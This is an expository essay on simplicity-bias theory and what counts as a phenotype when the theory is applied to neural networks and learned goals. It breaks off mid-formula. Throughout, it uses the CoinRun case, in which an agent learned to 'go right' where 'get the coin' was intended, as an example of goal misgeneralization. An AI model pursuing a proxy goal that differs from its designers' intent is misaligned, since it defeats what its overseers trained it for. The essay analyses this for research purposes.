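# What counts as the phenotype, and how complex it is, when simplicity-bias theory is applied to learned goals

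## What does simplicity-bias theory say?

Many input-output maps send a huge number of inputs to a much smaller number of outputs. Simplicity bias is the tendency, found in many such maps, for the most frequent outputs to be simple when the inputs are random, while any particular complex output is very rare. Physicists and biologists worked this out for cases such as RNA, where the input is a sequence of nucleotides and the output is the shape it folds into. The idea rests on algorithmic information theory, founded in the 1960s by Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Researchers have since applied simplicity bias to neural networks, and some people in AI safety now use similar reasoning to argue that trained systems should be expected to end up with simple goals.

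In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. The agent became good at the game, and an observer could have described what it had learned as either "get the coin" or "go right". When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it.

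One possible explanation for this is that training favours the simpler goal. *Reinforcement learning goal misgeneralization*, a forum post, argues roughly that going to the end of the level probably takes fewer parameters to encode than picking up the coin and then going to the end. More settings of the network's parameters would therefore encode it, so a search is more likely to find one of them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gives a similar-sounding explanation, but it concerns the simplicity of the agent's actions rather than of the goal's encoding. "Go right" is a simple pattern of actions because the agent only has to keep moving right.

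A genotype is the input to a map, and it is what someone samples or searches over. In biology it is a gene sequence, and here it is the parameter values (the adjustable numbers) of a neural network. A phenotype is the map's output, to which the theory assigns a probability and a complexity. For neural networks, the usual map is the parameter-function map, which takes the parameter values to the input-output function that the network computes. In a game-playing agent, that function is a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. A reward function, by contrast, scores situations and actions. The training signal in CoinRun is a reward function, but a goal can also be written as a reward function. The learned goal is what the trained system steers toward, which may differ from what its designers trained it to achieve.

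*CoinRun* (2023) expresses the two descriptions of the agent as reward functions, R for getting the coin and R′ for first reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels, R and R′ give the same scores and the same best policy. They differ only off-distribution, meaning on inputs of a kind that did not occur in training. "The simpler goal" could therefore mean the simpler reward function, the simpler policy or the simpler parameters. The forum post lists goals, but the parameters encode a policy. A footnote in the post connects the two with an intuition that simple goals generally allow simple policies, while complex goals have only complex ones. Simplicity-bias theory doesn't establish this link between goals and policies, but it does give "simple" a precise meaning and a reason why random inputs should favour simplicity.

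### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Vitányi describes it as the length of "the ultimately compressed version of a file" (*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, 2020). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list itself.

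The Kolmogorov complexity of x depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem says it does so only up to a constant. A program for one universal computer will run on another if a translator is put in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where the constant may be large but stops mattering for long enough strings. For short strings it can matter a great deal, as *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected reasonable computers to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which he thought good enough to speak of the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. But if the goals "get the coin" and "go right"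 both have short programs, a few hundred bits could easily be more than the whole difference between them.

No general method can compute K(x). Suppose some program could compute it for every string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. K(x) can still be approximated from above. A compressed file gives an upper bound on a string's complexity, but it doesn't rule out a shorter program.

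### The coding theorem

Now feed a universal computer random programs, with a coin flip for every bit. For technical reasons the theory uses computers on which no valid program is the beginning of another. The chance of hitting a particular program of length l is then 2^(−l), and the probability P(x) of getting the output x is the sum of these chances over all programs that print x. The shortest such program has length K(x), so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). That half is easy. In 1974 Leonid Levin published the other half, and together they make up the coding theorem:

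2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1))

Here O(1) is a quantity that stays below some fixed limit for every x. If one string is ten bits more complex than another, it is about a thousand times less likely, up to a constant factor. The upper bound on a string's probability isn't obvious, because it requires that a string with no short program never has so many long ones that their probabilities add up to something large. Levin's result guarantees this. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) puts it, if many programs produce a string, "there is also a short program producing the string".

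### A weaker bound for ordinary maps

RNA folding and neural networks of fixed size are not universal computers, so the coding theorem doesn't cover them. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version of the theorem for maps that give an output for every input. In the argument below, f is the map and n sets the size of its input space (there are 2^n binary inputs of length n).

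1. Go through all the inputs, apply f to each, and write down every output x together with its probability P(x), which is the share of inputs that lead to it. The table may be enormous, but the program that makes it is short for anyone who already has f and n.
2. Give every output in the table a binary codeword, short for common outputs and long for rare ones. A standard method, Shannon-Fano-Elias coding, gives lengths of about 1 − log2 P(x). An output that takes up a quarter of the inputs gets about 3 bits, and an output with a chance of one in a million gets about 21.
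3. To describe x, it now suffices to give the codeword and the instruction to rebuild the table and look it up. So K(x|f,n), the complexity of x for someone who already has f and n, is at most −log2 P(x) plus a constant.

Turning the last inequality around gives the bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1))

A common output has a short address in the table and therefore a short description, so a complex output can't be common.

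The trouble is that K(x|f,n) still depends on the map. An output could count as simple only because the map already contains it. To remove this dependence, Dingle and colleagues use the fact that K(x) exceeds K(x|f,n) by at most K(f) + K(n) and a constant. If the map and the size of its input space take few bits to describe compared with the output, then K(x|f,n) and K(x) are nearly the same, and the bound depends on the complexity of the output alone. The last step replaces K(x), which nobody can compute, with an approximate complexity K̃(x):

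P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as log2 of the number of outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among them, so that the bound for the most complex output is roughly the average probability. Their default guess for b is zero. For K̃ they mostly use a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads along a string and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. They present the final formula as an ansatz, a form that one assumes and then tests, so the support for it depends on how well it fits real maps.

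### The five conditions

The derivation and the approximation together need five conditions.

1. *Limited complexity.* The map must take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output. This rules out maps with a lot of detail of their own. A lookup table could send half of all inputs to one random-looking string, and that string would then be both very common and very complex. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) makes the general point: an arbitrarily complex map can remove any connection between probability and complexity.
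2. *Redundancy.* There must be many more inputs than outputs. This rules out one-to-one maps, where every output has the same probability and no bias of any sort can arise.
3. *Finite size.* The number of outputs must itself be large, or the unknown constants drown the effect. For RNA of around ten letters the bias is much less clear. A map whose only outputs were "get the coin" and "go right" would fail here.
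4. *Nonlinearity.* Linear maps show no bias. In arithmetic on bits, for example, a linear map sends equally many inputs to every output that it can reach.
5. *Good behaviour.* The map must not produce a large share of pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. A short program prints them, so their true complexity is low, but a compressor finds no pattern and rates them as complex. Such outputs could be common and look like violations of the bound, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes, although they are in fact simple.

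The first four concern the map, or the map together with the output chosen for it. The fifth is needed only because K(x) has to be approximated.

### Two tests

RNA is the best-studied case. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and parts of the chain bond with each other to form its secondary structure. For chains of length 55, there are about 1.3 × 10^33 sequences and around 10^13 structures. Dingle and colleagues drew 20,000 random sequences, computed how each would fold, wrote every structure as a string of bits and measured its complexity. There were too many structures to estimate probabilities by counting, so they used a separate sampling method. The value of a, calculated in advance from the number of structures, was 0.32, so the largest possible probability should halve with roughly every three units of added complexity. They set b from the sampled data. The resulting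 line ran close to the top of the plotted points, and the prediction was reasonable even with b at zero. About 0.1% of the structures account for more than half of all sequences. The test is limited because random sequences mostly fold into the common structures, so the 20,000 draws hardly touched the rare ones. There are probably many more rare structures, even among the simple ones.

The same 2018 paper describes a map without simplicity bias. The map multiplies a 32 × 32 matrix, whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, by a string of 32 bits, then writes a 0 for every negative result and a 1 for the rest. It is also strongly biased, since over half of the inputs produce fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the common outputs are no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix holds 1,024 independent entries and an output has only 32 bits, so the map falls far short of the first condition, and which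 outputs are common depends on the matrix's random entries. Dingle and colleagues then built matrices in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so that the first row determines everything. Simplicity bias appeared when the first row was very simple and disappeared as they made it more complex. Bias is therefore easy to get, but bias toward simplicity depends on the map being simple.

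The random matrix need not count against applying the theory to neural networks, even though it resembles a network layer. In that example, the matrix is a fixed part of the map, and the random draw picks the input string. In the parameter-function map, the random draw picks the weights, and the fixed part is the network's architecture, which usually has a short description. Whether the bound holds for this map has to be measured.

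Other maps have given results like those for RNA, including a model of the daily rhythm of cells, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) examined five equations from chaos theory and reported the bias in three. In the newest test, *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026), Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis simulated cubes that stick together according to random rules. A shape's probability fell roughly exponentially as the minimum information needed for its assembly rules increased. They argue that this happens because a shape with a short set of rules also arises from a great many longer sets. They also warn against judging simplicity by eye, because a straight rod of four cubes and a flat square of four cubes have the same overall symmetry, but the rod takes substantially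 more information to assemble, since its rules can't reuse parts as effectively.

### What an upper bound leaves open

The coding theorem gives both a lower and an upper bound on an output's probability. The weaker bound is only an upper bound, so a simple output may be common or very rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give a pair of RNA structures of length 15 that have the same score, 21.4, on their complexity measure. One is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rare one has several isolated single bonds, which RNA chemistry makes hard to form, and only unusually regular sequences fold into it.

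That last detail leads to a partial floor on probability, because regular inputs are scarce and the outputs that depend on them therefore have little combined probability. Dingle and colleagues show that all the outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), again up to a constant factor. For ten bits, that is around 0.2%. A random input will therefore usually give an output near the ceiling, even though most of the possible outputs may lie far below it. For the coin agent, proving that "go right" is simple, in whatever sense turns out to be relevant, would not show that it is probable. The architecture might rarely produce it, just as RNA rarely folds into a structure with a single bond.

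A second gap is that even if a given simple output is far more likely than a given complex one, a random draw may still usually produce something complex, because there are so many more complex outputs.

### An exact theory for one kind of machine

The evidence so far consists of an assumed formula and a collection of maps that fit it. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) instead solves one kind of map exactly. The machines consist of layers of Boolean functions, which turn several true-or-false values into one. Each function takes in all the values from the layer below. The map's input is a random choice of function for every position, and its output is the overall function that the machine computes.

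He introduces it with a puzzle about friends who are each either happy or sad. Your mood depends on Alice's and Bob's in one of 16 ways, all equally likely. Alice's mood and Bob's mood each depend on Carol's and Dan's, again in one of 16 equally likely ways. That makes 16³ = 4,096 arrangements, but there are still only 16 ways in which your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's. These 16 are not equally likely, and further layers make the differences in probability larger. The table gives the probability of each individual function, calculated from Fink's exact fractions.

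| Your mood as a function of Carol's and Dan's | Number of such functions | No layer between | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always happy, or always sad | 2 | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| Happy in one or in three of the four cases | 8 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Happy in two of the four cases | 6 | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The column for one layer shows the second gap described above. "Always happy" is four times as likely as any single function in the bottom row, but the six functions in that row are together more likely than "always happy", with a combined probability of about 25%. Two out of three draws give a mood that depends on somebody.

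For larger machines, Fink measures simplicity by information content, the number of bits needed to state how many entries in a function's table of results are "true" and then which ones. With no intermediate layers, all functions are equally likely. As layers are added, probability falls more steeply with information content, until each additional bit roughly halves a function's probability. Adding still more layers weakens this relation, because each layer has a fixed chance that all its rules are "always true", and when that happens the layers below it have no effect on the output. In very deep machines, the two constant functions, always true and always false, therefore have nearly all the probability. For functions of k arguments, this starts at a depth of around 2^k layers, which is 256 for k = 8.

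The result is elegant, but its notion of simplicity is coarse. In these machines, the probability of a function depends only on how many entries in its table are "true". Copying Carol and ignoring Dan therefore has the same probability, at every depth, as being happy when exactly one of the two is happy. Most people would call the first rule simpler because it depends on only one friend. The machines' bias is toward functions that are nearly constant. Fink conjectures that any repeated use of irreversible local rules (rules whose result doesn't reveal what went in) produces a bias toward simplicity, but he has not proved it.

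Fink also applies the theory to learning, which he treats as an input-output map with a constraint on the output. Someone who wants a classifier for cats and dogs is looking for any set of weights that gets the cats and dogs right, whatever it does with other images. Among the functions that meet the constraint, a machine with simplicity bias should tend to give a simple one. For the coin agent, the constraint is good play on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and the bias would make simple functions more likely among those that meet it. This assumes that training finds functions roughly in proportion to how many parameter settings produce them, whereas Fink's theory and the 2018 bound are both about random draws. It also assumes something about what is selected. In Fink's machines this is a complete table of results, and in the game it would be a policy, which gives an action for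 every possible screen. "Get the coin" and "go right" are not yet policies in this sense.

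## What can count as a phenotype?

The 2018 bound applies to the outputs of a map, so someone has to define those outputs before calculating the bound. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, point out that the definition of a phenotype depends on which property a biologist cares about. For an RNA molecule, that could be its secondary structure, its three-dimensional structure or its ability to speed up a particular chemical reaction. *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* splits the RNA map into two steps, from sequence to structure and from structure to function, and the output of either step could serve as the phenotype.

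The derivation of the bound works for any of these because it starts from a map that is already defined. But probability and complexity both depend on which output we choose as the phenotype, so the claim that simple phenotypes are common means little until we specify that choice.

### Turning a curve into a string

The model of the cell's daily rhythm in the 2018 paper shows how much detail a researcher can discard when defining a phenotype. It has nine equations with 15 adjustable parameters. Dingle and colleagues let each parameter take eight values, from 0.25 to 2 times its original value, which gives about 3 × 10^13 genotypes. For each genotype, the equations produce a curve of one chemical's concentration over time.

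Smooth curves are hard for the theory to handle, because if every parameter setting gives a slightly different curve, no curve is more common than any other. Dingle and colleagues therefore checked the curve at 50 moments and recorded a 1 where it was rising or flat and a 0 where it was falling. The phenotype is the resulting 50-bit string. It ignores the curve's height and steepness, so a weak rhythm and a strong one can have the same phenotype. With this definition, the model showed simplicity bias: half of the inputs produced just 2% of the strings, and most of the sampled strings had probabilities within a factor of ten to a hundred of the bound. There are more possible 50-bit strings (about 10^15) than parameter settings, so the map is many-to-one only because the model produces few of those strings.

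Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, used the same model with strings of 19 bits. They describe this length as a trade-off, because very short strings allow only a few phenotypes, while long ones allow so many that estimating their probabilities takes too much sampling. They also wrote a 0 for a flat stretch, where the 2018 paper had a 1. A curve that rises and then stays level would be all 1s in the earlier paper, but 1s followed by 0s in the later one. This difference in coding may rarely matter in practice, but it changes the phenotype's complexity without changing anything about the cell.

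Many ordinary phenotypes don't qualify at all. The 2025 paper excludes eye colour and height, since compressing them gives no meaningful measure of complexity.

### One molecule at several levels of detail

The full bonding pattern of an RNA molecule records, for every letter of the sequence, whether it is unpaired or which way it bonds, so any change in the bonds counts as a new structure. Related RNAs often differ in small ways, which suggests these differences don't matter much for what the molecule does. Biologists therefore also use "abstract shapes", which group the full patterns at five levels. Level 1 keeps the arrangement of all loops and unpaired stretches but ignores their lengths. Level 3 drops the unpaired stretches, and level 5 keeps only the arrangement of the helices (the bonded stretches), so a small bulge in the middle of a helix no longer counts.

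Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) compared these levels in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*. At length 55, the roughly 10^13 full bonding patterns reduce to an estimated 10^7 shapes at level 3 and, by the formula they use, about 26,000 at level 5. Each coarse shape has the combined probability of the many fine ones it includes, so fewer random sequences are needed to find the shapes that occur in nature. To find essentially all the shapes that a large database of natural RNA contains at this length, they needed about 10^7 sequences at level 1 but only about 10^4 at level 5.

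They chose the level partly to suit their data. They wanted to compare how often a structure occurs in nature with how often it occurs among random sequences, but a full bonding pattern rarely appears more than once in a database, so its natural frequency can't be measured. They used level 3 for molecules of length 40 and 55, and level 5 for longer ones. At length 55 the two frequencies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93, and the other levels gave essentially the same result. The choice of level therefore seems to matter little for RNA, but conclusions about other maps may depend on it more.

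Martin and Ahnert (2021), in *Insertions and deletions in the RNA sequence–structure map*, used shapes for a different reason. They wanted to study mutations that add or remove a letter, and full patterns of different lengths can never be the same. They chose level 2 over level 1 because, at level 1, breaking the outermost bond of a long helix could count as a change of shape, although it makes little difference to the molecule's energy.

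### Adding up probabilities

Coarse-graining means treating outputs that differ only in ignored details as the same output. The genotypes of all the merged phenotypes then belong to one larger phenotype, so the probabilities add:

P(X) = sum of P(x) over all fine phenotypes x in the coarse phenotype X

This sum can change which phenotype ranks first. The table below gives invented numbers for five structures, each with one or two hairpins (places where the chain folds back and bonds with itself) and with or without a loose tail.

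| Structure | Probability (invented) | Hairpins | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | one | no |
| B | 10% | one | yes |
| C | 25% | two | no |
| D | 20% | two | yes |
| E | 15% | two | yes |

Structure A is the most likely structure. If structures are grouped by their number of hairpins, "two hairpins" has a probability of 60% and "one hairpin" has 40%, so A, which has one hairpin, is not in the most likely group. Grouping them by whether they have a tail instead puts A in the most likely group, "no tail", which has a probability of 55%. The molecules and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

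In real RNA, the most probable phenotype can depend on how structures are grouped. In *Complete probabilistic analysis of RNA shapes*, Voß, Giegerich and Rehmsmeier (2006) studied an RNA switch that helps the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* control its genes for taking up glucose. The most probable single structure belonged to one shape, but a different shape had the highest total probability. When they grouped the shapes by function, the forms that stop the genes from being read had a total probability of about 79%, and those that let the reading continue had 17%. This fits experiments in which the switch is normally off. These probabilities describe how a single sequence fluctuates between folds, whereas simplicity bias concerns random sequences, but in both cases a group's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities.

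The example also shows that the phenotype can depend on how a sequence is assigned a shape. In the 2021 paper, Dingle and colleagues find a sequence's lowest-energy structure and then work out its shape. Martin and Ahnert add up the probabilities for each shape and take the most probable one. At the level of detail that Voß and colleagues used, the two procedures would give the *Bacillus* molecule different phenotypes.

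If goals are groups of policies, the same thing could happen in the coin game. The single most probable policy might be one that goes right, while the policies that count as getting the coin have more probability in total. Which goal is more probable would then depend on which policies belong in each group.

One might worry that a researcher could make any phenotype look common by drawing the groups to suit. The theory does have some protection against this, because the rule that sorts fine phenotypes into coarse ones is part of the map. "Count the hairpins" is a short rule, so it adds little to the map's complexity. It also can't make the phenotype much more complex, since a program that prints a fine phenotype can be followed by the rule:

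K(X) ≤ K(x) + K(sorting rule) + O(1)

A long list that assigns each structure to a group by hand is another matter, because it would break the condition of limited complexity.

The redundancy condition also rules out phenotypes so fine that every genotype has its own, and the finite-size condition rules out phenotypes so coarse that only a few remain.

Robustness, the average chance that changing one letter of the sequence leaves the phenotype unchanged, is one property that doesn't simply add up when phenotypes merge. Mohanty and colleagues considered all 1,653 ways of merging two phenotypes of RNA of length 12. In about 72% of cases, the merged phenotype would fall further below their approximate upper limit on robustness than either of the originals, because too few single-letter changes lead from one to the other. A coarse phenotype can therefore be common and yet consist of scattered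 regions. A search that moves through the genotypes in small steps, such as evolution or neural network training, may not get from one region to another.

### Traits that depend on the environment

The phenotypes so far are all single objects, such as a shape or a string. A policy covers many situations, and its closest biological counterpart is the reaction norm, which is how one genotype's trait varies across environments. For example, genetically identical water fleas can grow larger "helmets" on their heads when there are predators in the water. The trait is the size of one flea's helmet, and the reaction norm gives that size for each level of danger.

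The RNA studies avoid this complication by fixing the environment. Both the 2018 and 2021 papers use folds computed at 37 °C, the folding software's default. Some molecules fold differently at other temperatures, and a list of a molecule's folds at every temperature would be a different phenotype with its own complexity. Two sequences could have the same fold at 37 °C but different reaction norms, just as two agents could behave identically on every training level but differently when the coin is moved.

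A model of metabolism in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* comes nearer to a reaction norm. Its genotype is a list of chemical reactions that an organism's enzymes can carry out, and its phenotype is the set of food sources on which the organism can survive, which amounts to a yes or no for each environment. The researcher still has to choose which food sources to include, and the phenotype contains no information about any others.

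Reaction norms also help with a restriction in the 2025 paper. Dingle and colleagues require that the same genotype always give the same phenotype. They set aside patterns that vary because genes switch on at random and the environment keeps changing, and they expect that the theory would not apply to such patterns. If only the environment causes the variation, the genotype still gives the same reaction norm each time even though the trait varies, but random gene activity would remain a problem.

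The analogy is imperfect because a reaction norm over a few temperatures is a short list, while a policy for a video game has an entry for every possible screen. Measuring a policy's complexity therefore requires either finding a compact description of all those entries or choosing a sample of them.

### Five tests for a candidate

A neural network's phenotype could be its behaviour on some set of inputs or an objective represented inside it, among other candidates. The following tests come from the theory's conditions. The nonlinearity condition adds no test because the networks in question are all nonlinear.

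1. The parameters must fix the phenotype. If it also depends on something else, such as which inputs the network receives or who is interpreting it, that has to be settled in advance and become part of the map.
2. It must be possible to describe the phenotype as a discrete object, such as a string of bits. A vague description like "wants the coin" isn't enough until there is a rule for writing it down.
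3. Many parameter settings must give the same phenotype, while the number of possible phenotypes stays large. RNA of length 20 passes easily: *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* gives 1.1 × 10^12 sequences for 11,218 structures.
4. The phenotype must come from a map much simpler than itself. Everything between the parameters and the phenotype counts toward the map's complexity, including the architecture, any fixed inputs, the sorting rule and any procedure for reading a goal out of the network.
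5. There must be a usable estimate of the phenotype's complexity. For a string this can be a compressor, but other objects may offer several measures that perform differently. In the 2025 paper, Dingle and colleagues simulated the teeth of ringed seals and measured their complexity in two ways. Mutations were less likely to produce a tooth the more complexity it added, but the average rank correlation was −0.84 for a measure based on the tooth's cusps, or points, and only −0.53 for the other.

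## Can the phenotype be the network's behaviour, and on which inputs?

Behaviour is the most obvious candidate for a neural network's phenotype, and most of the evidence concerns it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied Dingle and colleagues' bound to neural networks and defined the parameter-function map to do so. A function here is a table of the network's answers to every input in some set. Their definition does not specify the set, and the choice affects both which networks share a phenotype and how complex that phenotype is.

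### Seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues' main test used a network small enough that they could go through every input. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, one for each combination, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They drew the network's parameters at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up.

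Some functions came up repeatedly in 10^10 draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one would account for about 1% of all draws. If this pattern holds for every function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but that is an extrapolation, because the draws could only reach the most common functions. In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires. Three other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

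This phenotype does well on the tests from biology. The parameters determine it, it is a string of bits, and many parameter settings give the same string. The map is also simple, since it consists of the architecture and an instruction to run through the input strings in order. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map's description grows much more slowly than the table as the number of input bits rises. But their argument is about large systems. With seven input bits, the table has only 128 bits, and a description of the network could easily take as many, so the measured bias is better evidence here than the derivation.

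### A thousand photographs

Because nobody can list every possible image, Valle Pérez and colleagues based a larger test on 1,000 random images from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They defined a function as the labels that a network gives to those images. Two networks that label them identically have the same phenotype, even if they disagree about every other image. The researchers drew 250 random parameter settings for a four-layer network and estimated the probability of each resulting labelling. The more complex labellings were less probable.

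The chosen images are a fixed part of this map and account for much of its complexity. One CIFAR10 image takes about 25,000 bits before compression, so a thousand take about 25 million, while a thousand yes-or-no labels take 1,000. The map is therefore far more complex than its output and doesn't meet the condition of limited complexity. The earlier form of the bound still applies, since it uses K(x|f,n), the complexity of an output for someone who already has the map. "Yes for animals, no for vehicles" is a simple labelling only given the map, images included. Written out as 0s and 1s for photographs in random order, the labels look much like a series of coin flips and can hardly be compressed. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a different measure here, the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the network's decision boundaries (the places where its label changes) fill the space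 around the images.

The same distinction applies to an agent. Its actions on a thousand game screens may follow a simple rule for someone who has the screens and look random to someone who doesn't.

### Training inputs alone

If the set contains only the training inputs, all networks that answer every training example correctly have the same table, and so the same phenotype. An agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to go right therefore have the same phenotype if they take the same actions on the training levels.

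The probability of fitting the training examples is still useful, because a high value suggests that the fit isn't luck. This probability, P(S), is the chance that a network with random parameters gets every example in S right, where S is the set of training examples with their correct answers. It equals the sum of P(f) over every function f that fits S. A function that is wrong on a fifth of all inputs has a chance of 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion, of getting 100 random examples right. So if one random network in a thousand fits all 100, almost all of the networks that fit must be wrong on less than a fifth of inputs.

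PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise. The first part of the name stands for "probably approximately correct", because the theory gives a limit on the error that holds with high probability. For a network drawn at random from those that fit S, the version in the 2018 paper is

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of training examples, the error is the expected share of new inputs from the same source that the network gets wrong, and δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky training set makes the limit wrong. With m = 100, P(S) = 1/1,000 and δ = 5%, the error is at most about 14%.

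Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the limit for networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the convolutional network had an error rate of 2.3% and the limit was 13.4%. On CIFAR10, the error rate was 32.0% and the limit was 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets sensibly and rise with the true error as researchers replace more of the labels with random ones. Working backwards from the MNIST limit gives a P(S) of around 10^(−620), which is far larger than the probability of about 10^(−3010) that coin flips would match all 10,000 labels.

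None of this helps predict what happened to the coin agent. The limit covers only new inputs from the same source as the training examples, and a level with the coin in a new place comes from a different source. P(S) also adds together the probabilities of the policies that get the coin and those that go right.

### Held-out inputs of the same kind

Now add inputs that the network didn't see in training but that come from the same source. Networks that fit S can differ on these, so the theory has something to rank. If a random draw of parameters happens to fit the training examples, the chance that it computes f is

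P(f|S) = P(f)/P(S)

for any function f that fits S, and zero for any other. The training examples remove functions from the list, but they don't change the relative odds of those that remain.

Training the network with seven binary inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations leaves its outputs on the other 64 open, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data perfectly. We will call each of these functions a completion. If one completion has a complexity of 20 bits and another has 60 bits, then with a = 1 the upper bounds on their probabilities are 2^(−20−b) and 2^(−60−b). The ratio of these bounds is 2^40, or about a trillion to one, and dividing both by P(S) doesn't change it.

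The bounds are only ceilings, and either function's probability may be far below its own, so they don't show that the simple completion is a trillion times as likely. If the simple one is 45 bits below its ceiling and the complex one is at its ceiling, the complex one is 32 times as likely. Such cases are rare among random draws, because Dingle and colleagues' partial floor limits the combined probability of everything at least Δ bits below the ceiling to about 2^(−Δ+1). But for networks that fit S, we have to divide that figure by P(S) too. With the P(S) of 10^(−620) from the MNIST example, the floor gives no information about functions less than about 2,060 bits below their ceilings.

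Complex completions also far outnumber simple ones. Changing some of the 20-bit completion's answers on the 64 open inputs gives other completions. About 2^40 of these changes can be described in 40 bits or less each, so there are at least around 2^40 completions of about 60 bits or less. If every function's probability were at its ceiling, these completions could together be as likely as the simple one.

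### Varying the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) examine this balance between probability and number in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used the same seven binary inputs, but their network had ten layers and a different kind of unit (tanh). With such units, the strength of the simplicity bias depends on the spread of the random weights. At the smallest spread in their main comparison, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its approximate complexity, while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. These two effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about equally likely to have a function of any given complexity.

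When the spread was eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that random networks mostly computed those.

The researchers then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs, starting from 1,000 random settings, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picks with equal probability among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. Louis, one of the researchers, adds in an article for the University of Oxford that networks also do no better than guessing when their results are averaged over all possible Boolean functions. The bias helps only because the functions people want networks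 to learn are usually simple.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between probability and complexity, because the researchers changed the bias and saw the errors change. One confound is that the spread of the weights also determines where training starts, which could affect the result in other ways. However, Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions, using only the random-draw probabilities and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions captured the main trends for three targets and several training set sizes.

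Their strongly biased networks most often learned a function that fit all the training examples but was simpler than the target. This is somewhat like the coin agent, although the functions here are tables of 128 answers and we don't need to attribute a goal to them.

In the seven-input system, the 64 held-out inputs are all those not used in training, so the training and test sets together cover every possible input. For images or games, they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The two agents could act identically on all held-out CoinRun levels that resemble the training levels, because the coin is still at the right-hand end. Giving the agents different phenotypes then requires including levels with the coin elsewhere. The formula for P(f|S) allows this because it works for any set of inputs.

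### All possible inputs

Defining the phenotype as the network's behaviour on every input would avoid having to choose which inputs count. In the forum post *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses such a phenotype to derive a limit on the prediction error of an idealised Bayesian learner. (SLT is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory.) The learner starts by giving equal weight to all parameter settings in a large box, predicts a yes-or-no label by averaging the settings' predictions, and after each label gives more weight to the settings that predicted it well.

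Pick any parameter setting w* as a reference. It computes a function f(w*), which gives a probability for each label. Then define

C(w*,ε,f) = −log2(share of the box that matches f(w*) on every input to within ε)

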